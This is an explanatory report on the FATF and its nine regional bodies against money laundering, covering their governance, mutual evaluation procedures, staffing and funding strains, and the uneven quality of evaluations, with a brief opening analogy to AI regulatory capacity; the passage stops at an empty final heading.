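# FATF-style regional bodies and the problem of states without regulatory capacity, in finance and in AI

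## What are the FATF-style regional bodies, and why do they exist?

The FATF-style regional bodies are nine intergovernmental organisations that promote the global standard against money laundering and check whether their member governments comply with it. The standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris with 40 members, most of them rich. The FATF and the nine regional bodies together form the Global Network, which covers more than 200 jurisdictions. Officials prefer "jurisdictions" to "countries" because places such as Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands run their own financial systems and count separately. Many jurisdictions have too few bank supervisors, financial investigators and analysts, and a large part of the regional bodies' job is getting a demanding standard to work there. Artificial intelligence poses a similar difficulty, since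 many governments have no agency able to test an advanced AI model, and the financial bodies have worked on the problem for over thirty years.

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime so that they look like legal income. A drug trafficker might mix cash into a restaurant's takings, send the money through companies in two or three other countries, and then buy an apartment block with it. Terrorist financing means raising or supplying money for terrorists and their attacks. That money often comes from legal sources such as wages or donations, so investigators have to focus more on where it is going than on where it came from. The FATF's standard also covers proliferation financing, which pays for the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

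Suppose only rich states made their banks check customers and report suspicious payments. A trafficker could open an account in a state without these rules, then wire the money to London or New York, where it would arrive as an ordinary transfer from a licensed bank. The receiving bank knows its own customer but has to rely on the sending bank's checks on the sender. One permissive jurisdiction with decent banking links can therefore undermine much of the checking done elsewhere.

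Smaller gaps matter too. The African Union Commission complained in 2019 that states in the same African economic community can have different rules, partly because some belonged to no regional body, and that criminals can exploit the difference. *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a literature review from U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, cites the complaint. FATF (2026) announced in February that its members had approved a report on offshore cryptocurrency firms, including how criminals profit from gaps in supervision between countries.

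Poor states have their own reasons to want money laundering stopped, since it drains capital they could invest in public services. But a state that closes a gap in its controls pays for the supervisors and investigators, while much of the benefit goes to other countries.

### The FATF and its standard

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, set up the FATF in 1989 to study money laundering methods, review what governments were already doing and propose countermeasures. The FATF is not based on a treaty. Its mandate expanded to include terrorist financing in 2001. For its first decade or so, the FATF dealt only with its own members, which were then a few rich states. Its policymakers began to look beyond those members in the late 1990s because finance had become more global, and most of the regional bodies were created between 1997 and 2004, as U4 reports.

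The standard consists of 40 requirements, the FATF Recommendations. They require a state to make money laundering a crime, oblige banks and some other businesses to identify their customers, supervise those firms, find out who really owns companies, and cooperate with foreign investigators. The state also needs a financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national agency that receives and analyses reports of suspicious transactions. The FATF first issued the Recommendations in 1990 and last overhauled the whole set in 2012, but it amends individual ones more often. In June 2026, it changed Recommendation 6 so that sanctions against terrorists would not block humanitarian aid, according to FATF (2026).

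Officials from other jurisdictions assess a state's whole system in a mutual evaluation, which ends in a published report with ratings. The ratings for technical compliance show whether the state has the laws, rules and institutions that the Recommendations require. Those for effectiveness show how well the system works in practice, judged against 11 goals that the FATF calls Immediate Outcomes. A state with an excellent money-laundering law but no convictions under it can score well for technical compliance and badly for effectiveness. Poor results can put a state on the FATF's public grey list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, so finance ministries take the ratings seriously.

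### The nine bodies

Each regional body evaluates its own members, sometimes jointly with the FATF when a state belongs to both. The headquarters locations in the table come from APG's *FATF-Style Regional Bodies (FSRBs)*, and some member counts are rounded.

| Body | Region | Founded | Seat | Members | Parent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APG (Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering) | Asia and the Pacific | 1997 | Sydney | about 40 | none |
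| CFATF (Caribbean Financial Action Task Force) | Caribbean basin | 1992 | Port of Spain | 25 | none |
| EAG (Eurasian Group) | Russia, Belarus, Central Asia, China and India | 2004 | Moscow | 9 | none |
| ESAAMLG (Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group) | Eastern and southern Africa | 1999 | Dar es Salaam | about 20 | none |
| GABAC (Action Group against Money Laundering in Central Africa) | Central Africa | 2000 | Libreville | 7 | Economic and Monetary Community of Central Africa |
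| GAFILAT (Financial Action Task Force of Latin America) | Latin America | 2000 | Buenos Aires | nearly 20 | none |
| GIABA (Inter-Governmental Action Group against Money Laundering in West Africa) | West Africa | 2000 | Dakar | nearly 20 | Economic Community of West African States |
| MENAFATF (Middle East and North Africa Financial Action Task Force) | Middle East and North Africa | 2004 | Manama | about 20 | none |
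| MONEYVAL (Committee of Experts on the Evaluation of Anti-Money Laundering Measures) | Europe, mostly states outside the FATF | 1997 | Strasbourg | over 30 | Council of Europe |

The bodies came about in different ways. The Caribbean body grew out of a meeting in Aruba in May 1990, less than a year after the G7 summit that created the FATF. Representatives from the Caribbean, Central America and elsewhere in the hemisphere drew up 19 recommendations of their own, designed for the region's circumstances. Ministers meeting in Kingston in November 1992 endorsed these alongside the FATF's and ordered the creation of a secretariat, according to CFATF.

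Asian governments took more persuading. From 1993, Australia paid for a "FATF-Asia Secretariat", whose staff lobbied them at symposia in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Thirteen founding members finally set up the APG at a fourth symposium, in Bangkok in February 1997. It is now the largest of the nine bodies in both membership and area. Australia added its own money to the members' contributions.

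The EAG says it was created to take in Eurasian countries that no existing body covered. EAG's *Members* lists six founding states in 2004; Uzbekistan joined the next year, and Turkmenistan and India about five years later. So the familiar picture of rich states exporting their rules is about half right. It fits the APG's early years fairly well but fits the Caribbean rather badly, because governments there started work on the problem before the FATF was looking much beyond its own members.

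The CFATF is a fair example of how such a body runs. Its top body, the Council of Ministers, admits members and appoints the executive director. Below it, a Plenary of senior officials meets at least twice a year and adopts evaluation reports, and a small permanent secretariat does the administrative and technical work. According to CFATF's *FAQs*, secretariat staff also arrange training and direct technical assistance, meaning outside help with drafting laws, training officials and building institutions, to the members that need it. Larger powers are also involved. The United States is a full member, while Canada, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom support the work without being members.

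Regional bodies also research how criminals in their region move money, and in this work they can follow local priorities. U4 gives an example from ESAAMLG, where Namibia's representative raised the problem of poaching and the illegal wildlife trade around 2013. Many countries in the region shared the problem, and the secretariat responded with a project on how large the trade was, who took part, how they paid each other and how they laundered the profits.

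### Autonomy on the FATF's terms

The FATF's *High-Level Principles* (2012) set out the rights and obligations that the FATF and the regional bodies have toward each other. The FATF's Plenary, its decision-making meeting of members, last updated them in February 2019. Under the Principles, the regional bodies are free-standing, and there is no hierarchy between them and the FATF. A body must have at least six members and must get its core funding from them, though it may accept outside money that does not compromise its impartiality. This arrangement gives several bodies little money and few staff.

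The FATF and the regional bodies can see each other's documents, including confidential ones, and attend each other's meetings. According to the Asia/Pacific body, the APG, the FATF's President attends APG meetings on the same footing as the APG's co-chairs attend FATF meetings. An official from an FATF member and one from a regional body's member jointly chair the working group that manages the relationship between the FATF and the regional bodies.

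Despite this equality, only the FATF may set the standard. *The future of the Global Network*, the FATF's strategic vision for the network, describes the FATF as the "guardian and arbiter" of how states apply the Recommendations, and the regional bodies as regional experts. The CFATF, which began with 19 recommendations of its own, now says that it "does not issue standards on its own". Evaluators in all ten organisations use a common methodology and common procedures. They must also interpret the Recommendations in the same way "to protect the FATF brand", according to the 2019 text of the Principles, as quoted by U4.

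The arrangement resembles a franchise. Each regional body hires its own staff and manages its own finances, while the FATF controls the standard and the assessment method and is concerned that one weak body could damage its reputation. There is a sound argument for this control, because a mutual evaluation is useful to a bank in Frankfurt only if a good rating from one regional body means the same as a good rating from another. But it gives the regional bodies limited room to adapt the standard or the method to members with very few officials.

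Membership in a regional body is formally voluntary, but states have little practical choice. If a state takes no part in one, the FATF has grounds to refer it to its International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), which examines weak performers and prepares listing decisions. Refusing membership can therefore lead to a place on the grey list.

The regional bodies keep some real powers. They choose their own members and officers, adopt their own evaluation reports and discipline members who fall behind. The CFATF, for example, can send a member a letter, then name it in a public statement, and finally suspend or expel it. The FATF copies such statements onto its own website, but it placed a note above one from November 2019 (CFATF, 2019) saying that publication there was not an official endorsement.

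Russia is the hardest test so far of the limits of the FATF's authority. In October 2022 the FATF barred Russia from attending regional bodies' meetings "as an FATF Member" (FATF, 2022), and in February 2023 it suspended Russia's membership. The suspension was still in force in June 2026. But Russia belongs to the EAG in its own right and hosts its headquarters. The EAG held its plenary week in Moscow in May 2025, and Asia-Plus' *The 42nd plenary week of EGA ongoing in Moscow* (2025) still listed Russia among the nine member states. The FATF either could not remove Russia from the EAG or chose not to try.

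### A voice without a veto

The FATF's Plenary adopts standards by consensus, which in effect gives each member a veto. The FATF currently lists 40 members, made up of 38 jurisdictions, including Russia, plus the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. South Africa is the only African state among them, so no state in the West African region covered by GIABA or the Central African region covered by GABAC has a veto over the rules it lives under. A state cannot rely on hard work to gain membership, because the FATF admits members that it considers "strategically important". That depends partly on having a large population, a large economy and a developed banking sector, which a small, poor state can do little to change.

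Non-members take part through their regional bodies instead. In 2005 the FATF created the status of associate member for these bodies, which lets their delegates attend its meetings, join working groups and speak on policy. NGM's *About the FATF*, citing the FATF's own figures, reports that 146 jurisdictions attended the three plenary meetings of 2024–25 in person. The FATF has only 38 member jurisdictions, so at least 108 of these were non-members. Associate members can argue against a proposal, but they can't block it because they have no part in the consensus.

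Critics say that this leaves most of the world following rules that others made. The sharpest criticism in U4's review is from Moraes, who wrote in 2022 that the regional bodies' contribution seems "disproportionately devoted to monitoring and ensuring compliance" and has little to do with shaping the standard or the agenda. Ghoshray argued in 2015 that unequal bargaining power had tilted the Recommendations towards the circumstances of developed countries.

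The FATF's own 2008 guidance for low-capacity countries offers some support for that. It acknowledged that the standards "presume a level of formality in the economy", which is a problem where much business is done in cash and many people have no identity papers. The guidance offered help with deciding what to do first, but gave little detail about how evaluators would allow for such conditions.

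Outsiders cannot easily establish how much influence non-members have. Under the Principles, the regional bodies' contributions are supposed to matter as much as members' when the FATF sets the standard. But the FATF holds many of its meetings in private and does not usually publish detailed records of its plenaries, so U4 found little evidence of whether this happens in practice. Some scholars are less critical than Moraes. Pavlidis, writing in 2021, accepted that the laws of the United States and a few other countries strongly influenced the first Recommendations, but argued that the standard has since grown through continuous comparison of national laws, with the successful ones becoming global rules.

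The main defence of the present arrangement is that equal votes would dilute the standard. Stephenson, in a 2021 piece that U4 summarises, argued that the FATF's structure should first serve the strength and content of the Recommendations, and that giving every jurisdiction an equal vote could result in a "watering down". This is a serious worry, and the consensus rule makes it worse. The FATF already needs all 40 members to agree before it can tighten a requirement. If 200 jurisdictions had a veto, any government that profits from lax rules could block the change.

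The objection is weaker against other reforms, though. In 2021 the FACTI Panel, a UN-backed panel on financial integrity, proposed a constituency system, in which groups of states share seats. This would add only a few vetoes, far fewer than 160. Strict standards can also fail. The UN's Office of the Special Adviser on Africa reported in 2022 that some countries had rushed laws through under threat of sanctions, then backed away from applying them because they lacked money, expertise and political will. Strict rules do little to close the gap in the network if they aren't applied. It is unclear whether a bigger say in drafting would have led those governments to apply the rules, since they would still have been short of money.

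The FATF has tried to give non-members more of a voice without changing voting rights. Its guest initiative, which began in October 2024, was meant for countries whose regional bodies have few or no FATF members, according to CFATF's *The Cayman Islands participates in first FATF Regional Bodies’ Guest Initiative* (2024). The FATF President invites a jurisdiction to attend plenaries and working groups for a year, with its own seat and under its own flag. The Cayman Islands and Senegal were the first guests, followed by Kenya in February 2025 and Jamaica and Nigeria in October 2025. Barbados, Namibia and Thailand began their year in October 2026, according to O’Donoghue's *FATF adds Barbados, Namibia and Thailand to its ‘Guest Initiative’*.

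Attending the FATF as a guest is worthwhile for a small state. Namibia came off the grey list in June 2026, and four months later its officials were at what the country's Financial Intelligence Centre called the FATF's "Main Table" (The Brief, 2026). But only eight of the roughly 160 jurisdictions outside the FATF have been guests in two years, and guests attend only the open sessions.

The FATF launched a Global Strategy Group in the same month that Namibia left the list. In this group, the FATF President and the chairs of the regional bodies discuss risks that cross regions and the direction of the network. The group only advises, and the FATF's 40 members still adopt the standard.

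## What does an evaluation demand, and what resources do the regional bodies have?

Each regional body evaluates its members against the standard once a round, however little say they have in it. An evaluation takes about 15 months, from the country's first submission to the vote on the report. Officials of other member governments do most of the work, with help from a small secretariat. The bodies have much less time per member in the current six-year round than they had in the last one, and at least two already plan to overrun it.

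Evaluations follow much the same steps in every region because the FATF's secretariat checks each body's rules against a common text, the Universal Procedures. In May 2025, ESAAMLG, the body for eastern and southern Africa, set the following timetable for its third round (ESAAMLG, 2025).

| When | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months or more before the Plenary | Agreement on a broad timetable | Country and secretariat |
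| 7 months before the visit | Submission on laws, institutions and risks | Country |
| 6 months before the visit | Draft note on where to focus | Assessors |
| 5 months before the visit | First technical draft | Assessors |
| 4 months before the visit | Evidence of effectiveness | Country |
| 3 months before the visit | Second technical draft, with provisional ratings | Assessors |
| 2 months before the visit | First findings on effectiveness, with questions | Assessors |
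| Visit | 13 to 16 working days in the country | Assessors and secretariat |
| 5 weeks after the visit | First full draft | Assessors |
| 4 weeks later | Comments | Country |
| 4 weeks later | Second full draft | Assessors |
| 3 weeks later | Comments | Outside reviewers and country |
| 9 weeks or more before the Plenary | Face-to-face meeting | Assessors and country |
| 6 weeks before the Plenary | Circulation to all members | Secretariat |
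| 29 weeks or more after the visit | Discussion and adoption | Plenary |
| About 6 weeks after adoption | Publication | Secretariat |

### Before the visit

The secretariat first has to find a team, usually five or six assessors from member governments, including at least one legal, one financial and one law enforcement expert. All must have completed an assessor course, which takes about a week, and the secretariat keeps a list of the trainees who did best. MONEYVAL, the European body, held one course with the FATF in Helsinki in January 2024 for 45 experts, and another in Riga that April for 39, according to its *Annual Report for 2024* (2025).

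Besides visiting the country, assessors read its submissions, join conference calls, write the drafts, return for the face-to-face meeting, defend the report at the Plenary and correct it afterwards. ESAAMLG suggests that assessors' managers count this work in annual appraisals, presumably because some employers treat it as a distraction from their regular jobs.

The evaluated country should appoint a national coordinator senior enough to get answers from other agencies, and it pays for its own officials' training. It also has the burden of proving that its system works, and the assessors have no duty to find evidence the country can't provide.

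The first submission covers the law and the country's risks. The assessors use the risk material to decide which topics deserve more or less attention. The FATF's secretariat also asks other governments how well the country has cooperated with their investigators. Risks can be quite specific. Niue, a Pacific island with about 1,600 residents, rates its own money laundering risk as low and its terrorist financing risk as very low. But it runs an open international ship register, which owners under sanctions could use to hide their vessels, and its evaluators worried about how closely the government watched it. The Niue case comes from *參加 2025 年亞太防制洗錢組織年會（APG Annual Meeting）出國報告* (蘇, 葉 and colleagues, 2025), a report by Taiwan's delegation to the August 2025 annual meeting of the Asia/Pacific body, the APG.

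Assessors then review technical compliance from their desks. They split each Recommendation into criteria and judge whether the country meets each one fully, mostly, partly or not at all. From this they rate the whole Recommendation compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, giving more weight to the criteria that matter most in that country. ESAAMLG's procedures save some effort by having assessors re-examine a Recommendation only if the country has changed its rules or the FATF has changed the standard. For the rest, assessors carry over the old analysis. That saving may shrink, because by December 2025 the FATF had removed the distinction between re-examined and carried-over Recommendations from the technical part of the report, according to MONEYVAL's *70th Plenary Meeting* (2025).

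Evidence of effectiveness is harder to produce. For each of the 11 Immediate Outcomes, the country has to supply statistics and cases showing that its system gets results, such as how investigators used financial intelligence or how much criminal property the courts confiscated. A ministry can draft a law for the evaluation, but it can't recover five years of court statistics that nobody kept. Several delegations at the APG's 2025 meeting complained that such data was hard to gather, and the secretariat advised them to build databases well in advance, as 蘇 and colleagues report.

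These demands are harder for very small states to meet. Niue has five customs officers, and its financial intelligence unit recently grew to two people. An evaluation team of the size ESAAMLG normally sends, including secretariat staff, would outnumber both agencies combined.

### The visit and the report

The visit starts with a day of preparation, followed by nine or ten days of meetings with ministries, police, supervisors, banks and other firms. Assessors can ask to meet private firms without a government official present if they think people would otherwise hold back. They spend the last two or three days agreeing on provisional ratings and main findings, which they present to the country before they leave. A law counts towards the ratings only if it is in force by the end of the visit, so governments have a strong incentive to get bills through parliament just before the assessors arrive.

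Evaluations cost more for ESAAMLG members that work in French or Portuguese, because ESAAMLG works in English. These countries must supply their laws in English as well as in the original, and they have to hire interpreters themselves if they want to use their own language during the visit.

The months after the visit are spent mostly on drafts and comments. Three outside reviewers, normally two from ESAAMLG's members and one from elsewhere, check the draft for quality and consistency. They can't change it, but the assessors must answer their substantive comments in writing. The main report should be no more than 100 pages, with a technical annex of up to 60.

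When a report reaches the Plenary, officials discuss only the main disputes, usually five and at most seven, over three or four hours. They can change the text only by consensus, but they still have real power over the ratings. MONEYVAL records that in December 2025 its Plenary lowered Serbia's rating on confiscation law from largely to partially compliant, because Serbian law did not allow courts to confiscate assets without a conviction.

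In ESAAMLG, ministers then have to approve the report, either at their annual meeting or in writing. A written approval goes through unless at least a third of them object within two weeks. Reports are normally published about six weeks after adoption, once the other bodies have had a chance to raise concerns, but publication can take much longer. Latvia was the first country in the Global Network to go through the new round, with a visit in November 2024 and a Plenary discussion in June 2025. MONEYVAL had still not published the report in mid-December 2025, because two FATF delegations had questioned how it dealt with asset recovery.

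### A shorter cycle and a single deadline

The last round of evaluations was slow. The FATF issued the assessment method in 2013, and the APG adopted its last reports under that method in August 2025. One of them was on the Maldives, whose previous evaluation dated from 2011. A bank deciding in 2024 whether to deal with Maldivian customers would have had a 13-year-old assessment to consult.

The new cycle is six years. Reports will be more up to date, and governments will have less time to neglect problems between visits. But the FATF's President at the time, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, told the APG meeting that a faster round would mean more work for secretariats and governments and would need more people and money. The regional bodies are already taking longer than six years. MONEYVAL expects its round to last about seven and a half years from June 2025, and the APG's members have agreed to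 extend theirs to 2033.

For follow-up, each report now comes with a list of Key Recommended Actions, normally no more than two or three for each Immediate Outcome. The president of ESAAMLG sends the list to the responsible minister. The country then has three years to fully or largely complete the actions, raise its weak technical ratings to largely compliant, and adapt to any changes in the standard.

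In practice it has less time than that. A country with serious weaknesses goes into enhanced follow-up, where other members' experts analyse its progress. It has to submit its material eight months before the Plenary, and new laws usually count only if they are in force by then. That leaves about 28 months from the adoption of the report, which is tight for a government that needs to pass a law, recruit supervisors and then show that they have carried out supervision.

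Many states will end up in enhanced follow-up. Under ESAAMLG's rules, a state is placed there if it receives a single low rating for effectiveness, a single non-compliant rating, or five partially compliant ratings. One partially compliant rating is enough if it is on any of six core Recommendations, which cover matters such as customer checks and suspicious transaction reports. In MONEYVAL's last round, 20 of the 33 jurisdictions went into enhanced follow-up, though its thresholds may have differed.

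The old approach let problems remain unresolved through several follow-up reports. Poland had filed three enhanced follow-up reports by December 2025 and was still partially compliant with two core Recommendations, on the terrorist financing offence and suspicious transaction reporting. The Slovak Republic needed a fourth report to fix its rules on customer checks. ESAAMLG now follows a fixed sequence when a country misses the three-year deadline. It sends a high-level mission to meet ministers within six months, then issues a public statement if the problems continue. It can also recommend that the ICRG review the country, and ministers can suspend or expel a member.

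Countries with good reports get lighter follow-up. They assess their own progress on effectiveness, and nobody analyses the result unless they admit to having fallen short. ESAAMLG publishes only the technical part of their follow-up. This arrangement saves the secretariat work, but a country can overstate its progress with little risk of a challenge until the next evaluation.

### Four evaluations at once

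A regional body with 21 members, about the size of ESAAMLG, has to start 21 ÷ 7 = 3 evaluations a year to evaluate all of them in seven years. Each evaluation lasts 15 months, or 1.25 years, so on average 3 × 1.25 = 3.75 are running at any time. In a twelve-year round, the same body would start 1.75 a year and have about 2.2 running, so the shorter round increases the load by roughly 70%.

ESAAMLG's calendar can only just fit this. Its senior officials hold two Plenaries a year and normally discuss one report at the Plenary before the ministers' meeting and two at the other. At three reports a year, ESAAMLG can cover 21 members in seven years if nobody misses a slot, but only 18 in six years. It therefore allows changes to the schedule only in exceptional cases, such as an unexpected election or unrest that would put the assessors at risk. Other disruptions are bound to come up. At MONEYVAL,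 for example, Lithuania has asked to postpone its evaluation because it will hold the presidency of the Council of the European Union, and MONEYVAL may have to move Ukraine's evaluation to make room.

Each evaluation also leads to a follow-up report three years after adoption, so the body eventually handles three of these a year as well. If all three were in enhanced follow-up and took eight months each, two would be in progress at any time. The workload is no lighter early in the round, because cases from the previous round are still open. At its December 2025 Plenary, MONEYVAL adopted one new evaluation and seven follow-up reports from the previous round.

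A seven-year round makes it harder to find enough assessors. Three evaluations a year need 15 to 18 assessors, compared with nine to eleven a year in a twelve-year round. Over the seven years, 21 evaluations create 105 to 126 places on assessment teams, or five or six per member. ESAAMLG requires each member to provide at least one assessor during the round. If every member provided only one, ESAAMLG would have 21 people for more than 100 places. To fill the rest, either a few members must send far more than their share or the same people must serve repeatedly.

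The secretariat's workload is easier to estimate. ESAAMLG considers three secretariat experts optimal for most evaluations. The table applies that number to the bodies' own schedules to estimate roughly how many experts they need for evaluations alone. It assumes each expert works on one evaluation at a time for the full 15 months, and leaves out 12 APG members that also belong to the FATF, since the FATF normally leads their evaluations.

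| Body and length of round | Evaluations | Started per year | Running at once | Experts needed | Experts per member evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21-member body, 12 years | 21 | 1.75 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| 21-member body, 7 years | 21 | 3.0 | 3.75 | 11.3 | 0.54 |
| MONEYVAL, 7.5 years | 33 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 16.5 | 0.50 |
| APG without joint members, 2027–2032 | 29 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 0.62 |
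| APG without joint members, 2027–2033 | 29 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 0.54 |

In every row, the body needs 3.75 experts for each evaluation it starts in a year. If each expert handled two evaluations at once, it would need half as many, but the drafts would probably be worse. The figures exclude follow-up reports, training, research, translation and administration, so a whole secretariat would have to be larger.

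Averages also understate the workload in the busiest years. The schedule that the APG's members approved in August 2025 set three of these 29 reports for 2027, six for 2028, five for 2029, three for 2030, five for 2031 and seven for 2032. The APG would have had to hold extra meetings in 2028, 2031 and 2032 to adopt them all. By the same arithmetic, the extension to 2033 means it needs between two and three fewer full-time experts. MONEYVAL has so far kept a steadier pace, with three visits in 2025 and four planned for 2026. It will need between four and five a year after that to finish on time.

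### Where the money comes from

Relying on members for core funding is hardest on the bodies with the poorest members, because the governments that need the most help also pay the dues. Some costs don't appear in a body's budget. For ESAAMLG, these include the evaluated country's training and interpreters.

Host governments often help, as Australia has done for the APG. Other members take turns hosting meetings and courses. Japan, as the APG's co-chair, paid for a workshop in Fiji that prepared Pacific members for their evaluations.

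MONEYVAL's secretariat is part of its parent organisation, the Council of Europe, and the same staff also serve the states that have joined the Council's convention on money laundering and terrorist financing. A parent organisation gives a body offices, an administration and some protection from members that pay late. But in its report for 2024, MONEYVAL called voluntary contributions and the secondment of experienced officials "essential" to keep up the pace and quality of evaluations, and its chair appealed to every member for money.

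Donors also provide some of the funding. The APG has announced a voluntary contribution from Canada to its secretariat for assessor training, evaluations and technical assistance. But donors often tie their money to particular projects. New Zealand finances a five-year programme for Pacific members, which the APG's secretariat runs. The African Development Bank is supporting ESAAMLG with a $5.2 million project for technical assistance to five countries. Germany's development agency, GIZ, paid for a platform on which financial intelligence units in the region exchange information. These projects may be very useful, but they do little to staff evaluation teams.

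Some of the bodies' budgets are surprisingly hard to find. The APG says it covers its financial performance in an annual report, most recently for 2024–25. ESAAMLG is less open. In August 2025 its members approved a budget for 2026/27 and audited accounts for 2024/25, but its announcement gave no amounts. As of September 2025, the latest regular annual report among ESAAMLG's *Annual Reports* was for 2016–17, and the only later ones marked its 20th and 25th anniversaries. An organisation that asks governments for detailed statistics on their own performance could reasonably publish its budget and staff numbers.

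### Short of people

The APG ended 2024–25 with a surplus of A$40,152, which 蘇 and colleagues attribute to unfilled posts in the secretariat. Their discussion of the accounts does not mention unpaid contributions. The secretariat was reorganising and moving offices that year, and several people took turns as acting deputy head. It expected to need more money as the new round got under way.

A working group of APG members had drawn up a long-term resource plan, and the August 2025 meeting accepted its main proposals. The People's Bank of China's *The 27th Annual Meeting of the APG Held in Japan* lists the plan among the meeting's key governance issues. Besides the extension to 2033, the APG will ask the FATF to allow simpler evaluations for three smaller APG members, ask the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to carry out some evaluations, and try to fill its vacancies quickly.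 The group will also review the formula that sets members' contributions.

The proposal for simpler evaluations seems the most sensible of these. Niue had never had a money laundering case, yet its report covered the same 11 Immediate Outcomes as everyone else's. Several delegations argued at the meeting that the method didn't suit places that small, and the chairs of the evaluation committee said the FATF should discuss it. The APG can't make the change alone, because the FATF controls the method.

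Handing evaluations to the IMF or the World Bank is an established practice. ESAAMLG's rules allow it with the country's consent, and MONEYVAL has considered asking the World Bank to evaluate Lithuania. Handing over an evaluation reduces the regional body's workload, but its members still have to discuss and adopt the report.

The APG's other main hope is secondments. Under a framework members adopted at the meeting, governments will lend the secretariat three to five officials a year for the next seven years. Each will stay for one year, with the option of a second. If the APG needs about 15 experts for its own evaluations, as the calculation above suggests, secondees could make up a fifth to a third of them. But an evaluation takes 15 months, so an official who stays only one year will leave before finishing one. The secretariat also said it could not take secondees until it had a team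 to look after them.

MONEYVAL already relies on secondees. It reports that in December 2025 the Council of Europe thanked Albania, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Monaco and the United Kingdom for lending staff, and Malta for a financial contribution. The Council called this help "instrumental" in carrying out MONEYVAL's strategy. But secondment also creates a conflict of interest. Albania and Armenia were both under evaluation at the time, and MONEYVAL was still following up on Azerbaijan. Keeping secondees away from work on their own country deals with part of the problem, but they may still hesitate to annoy a neighbouring country that will soon be judging their government.

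More training alone won't solve the shortage of assessors. The APG's secretariat found that too many people who took its assessor course did not want to serve as assessors. They wanted to learn the standard, often to prepare for their own country's evaluation. The secretariat now plans to hold fewer assessor courses and more general ones, and it has asked members to send only people willing to serve to the assessor courses. It also wants experienced assessors to mentor new ones during reviews of follow-up reports.

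Taiwan, which has a well-staffed administration, already has 22 trained people, while the APG's target for it is five assessors and three reviewers over the round. The target is close to the five or six assessors per member that a full round requires, but it isn't binding. A country with two people in its financial intelligence unit can hardly send one of them abroad for three weeks and then have them spend months writing about another country's banks. Better-staffed governments are therefore likely to do much of the evaluating. The team for the Maldives, for instance, included officials from India, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Canada.

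Regional bodies put evaluations first when they are short of resources. Under its procedures, ESAAMLG is to review its other projects if resources are tight, so that reports and follow-up get priority. To save the secretariat's time, the APG's members dissolved the committee that oversaw technical assistance and research on laundering methods, and moved its decisions to the governance committee. Prioritising evaluations makes sense for an organisation with a fixed schedule of reports, but weaker members may lose some of the help they need to do well in them.

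The APG's budget for 2025–26 involved the same choice. The secretariat drew up four options. "Lean" paid for evaluations and the essential core programmes, and the next option added two staff to manage secondees. "Fit-for-purpose" would also have given members more help preparing for evaluations, and "Leading" would have made the APG the foremost regional body. After consulting members, the secretariat presented only the two cheapest options to the meeting, and members chose "Lean" with the two extra staff.

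## How uneven are the evaluations, and why?

Mutual evaluations differ a good deal in quality, both between regional bodies and within them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported this in 2006 and still reported a milder version of the problem in 2023. Stronger checks since 2014 have probably helped, but the evidence is mostly the IMF's own judgement. One cause is that regional bodies rely on busy officials who rarely do evaluations. A deeper cause is that assessors must judge how well a whole system works, often in countries that keep few records.

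These differences matter because a harsh report can start a state on the way to the grey list, while a generous one can lead a foreign bank to trust controls that barely exist. The IMF also uses the reports when it reviews its members' economies and designs loan programmes, so it has its own reasons to want them to be accurate.

### How the network checks a report

In 2014 the FATF introduced a tougher quality and consistency review, according to the IMF's *Review of the Fund's AML/CFT Strategy* (2018). The FATF's review applies to all twelve organisations that evaluate countries: the FATF itself, the nine regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank.

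Before the visit, outside reviewers read the assessors' note on where to focus, because a team that spends its visit on the wrong topics can't fix that by redrafting the report. Later they check a draft of the report for incomplete analysis and for ratings that the analysis doesn't support. If the assessors rewrite much of the draft, the reviewers sometimes check it again. Every delegation sees the reviewers' comments and the assessors' answers before the Plenary, which makes it awkward for assessors to dismiss a good criticism.

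Delegations also comment on the draft, and the five to seven issues that the Plenary debates come from those comments. A report contains 51 ratings, and most of them are published without a debate.

The regional body then circulates the adopted report to delegations across the Global Network. Under the rules the IMF described in 2018, if two or more delegations raise the same issue, the report no longer counts as adopted and the FATF discusses it. Governments outside the region can therefore reopen a report that the region's own members have approved. If a report remains poor, the final sanction is to withhold the network's common cover, and the country then counts as unassessed. This sanction is severe, but it falls largely on the country, which may have cooperated fully with a weak assessment team.

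The IMF mentions no report that ended this way, but the milder measures have been used. By September 2018 the twelve organisations had published 55 reports under the new method. In five cases, reviewers found problems serious enough to postpone the Plenary discussion. In eight, or about one in seven, objections after adoption put the report on hold, and the text changed before publication.

The IMF did not name the countries or the bodies responsible, and its figures include reports by the FATF and by the IMF itself. The figures also come too early to cover some of the poorest regions properly, because GIABA in West Africa had only started its round that year and GABAC in Central Africa was still working on its first evaluation.

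### What the IMF found

The IMF's executive directors, who represent its member governments, asked staff to examine the reports that the FATF and the regional bodies were producing. *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism*, the staff's 2006 paper, found wide variation between the bodies and among reports by the same body. A large majority of reports were of high or medium quality on the main components, but assessors were better at describing a system than at grading it. A specialist can form a view from the description, but a bank comparing a hundred countries will mostly use the ratings.

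The IMF's directors sounded more worried than its staff. Reuters' *IMF says terror finance oversight varies greatly* (2006) quoted their concern over "the poorer quality of reports prepared by some other assessor bodies". The IMF may well have been right, but it wasn't neutral, because it also evaluates countries and was judging its fellow evaluators. The remedies at the time were standard documents, stronger internal reviews and more training.

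By 2018 the IMF thought the quality of evaluations was improving, although judging effectiveness remained particularly difficult. It acknowledged that some published reports still contained deficiencies and that nobody had formally reviewed the reports as a group.

The IMF's *2023 Review* of its anti-money-laundering strategy reached much the same conclusion when 160 reports were out, but added that fewer reports had significant problems. IMF staff had seen drafts improve between the outside review and adoption, partly because assessors took the IMF's advice. But Plenaries had still adopted some reports with unresolved concerns, which FATF members also recognised. In the background papers, staff wrote of "notable differences" in the quality of reports from some bodies, but credited many of them with significant progress.

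These findings deserve some weight because IMF staff had served as outside reviewers on 32 evaluations by September 2023, about one for every five reports published. But the 2023 review gives no count of flawed reports, names no bodies and doesn't update the 2018 figures on postponed and reopened reports, so the share of flawed reports could have fallen from one in four to one in five, or to one in fifty.

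### Early signs from the new round

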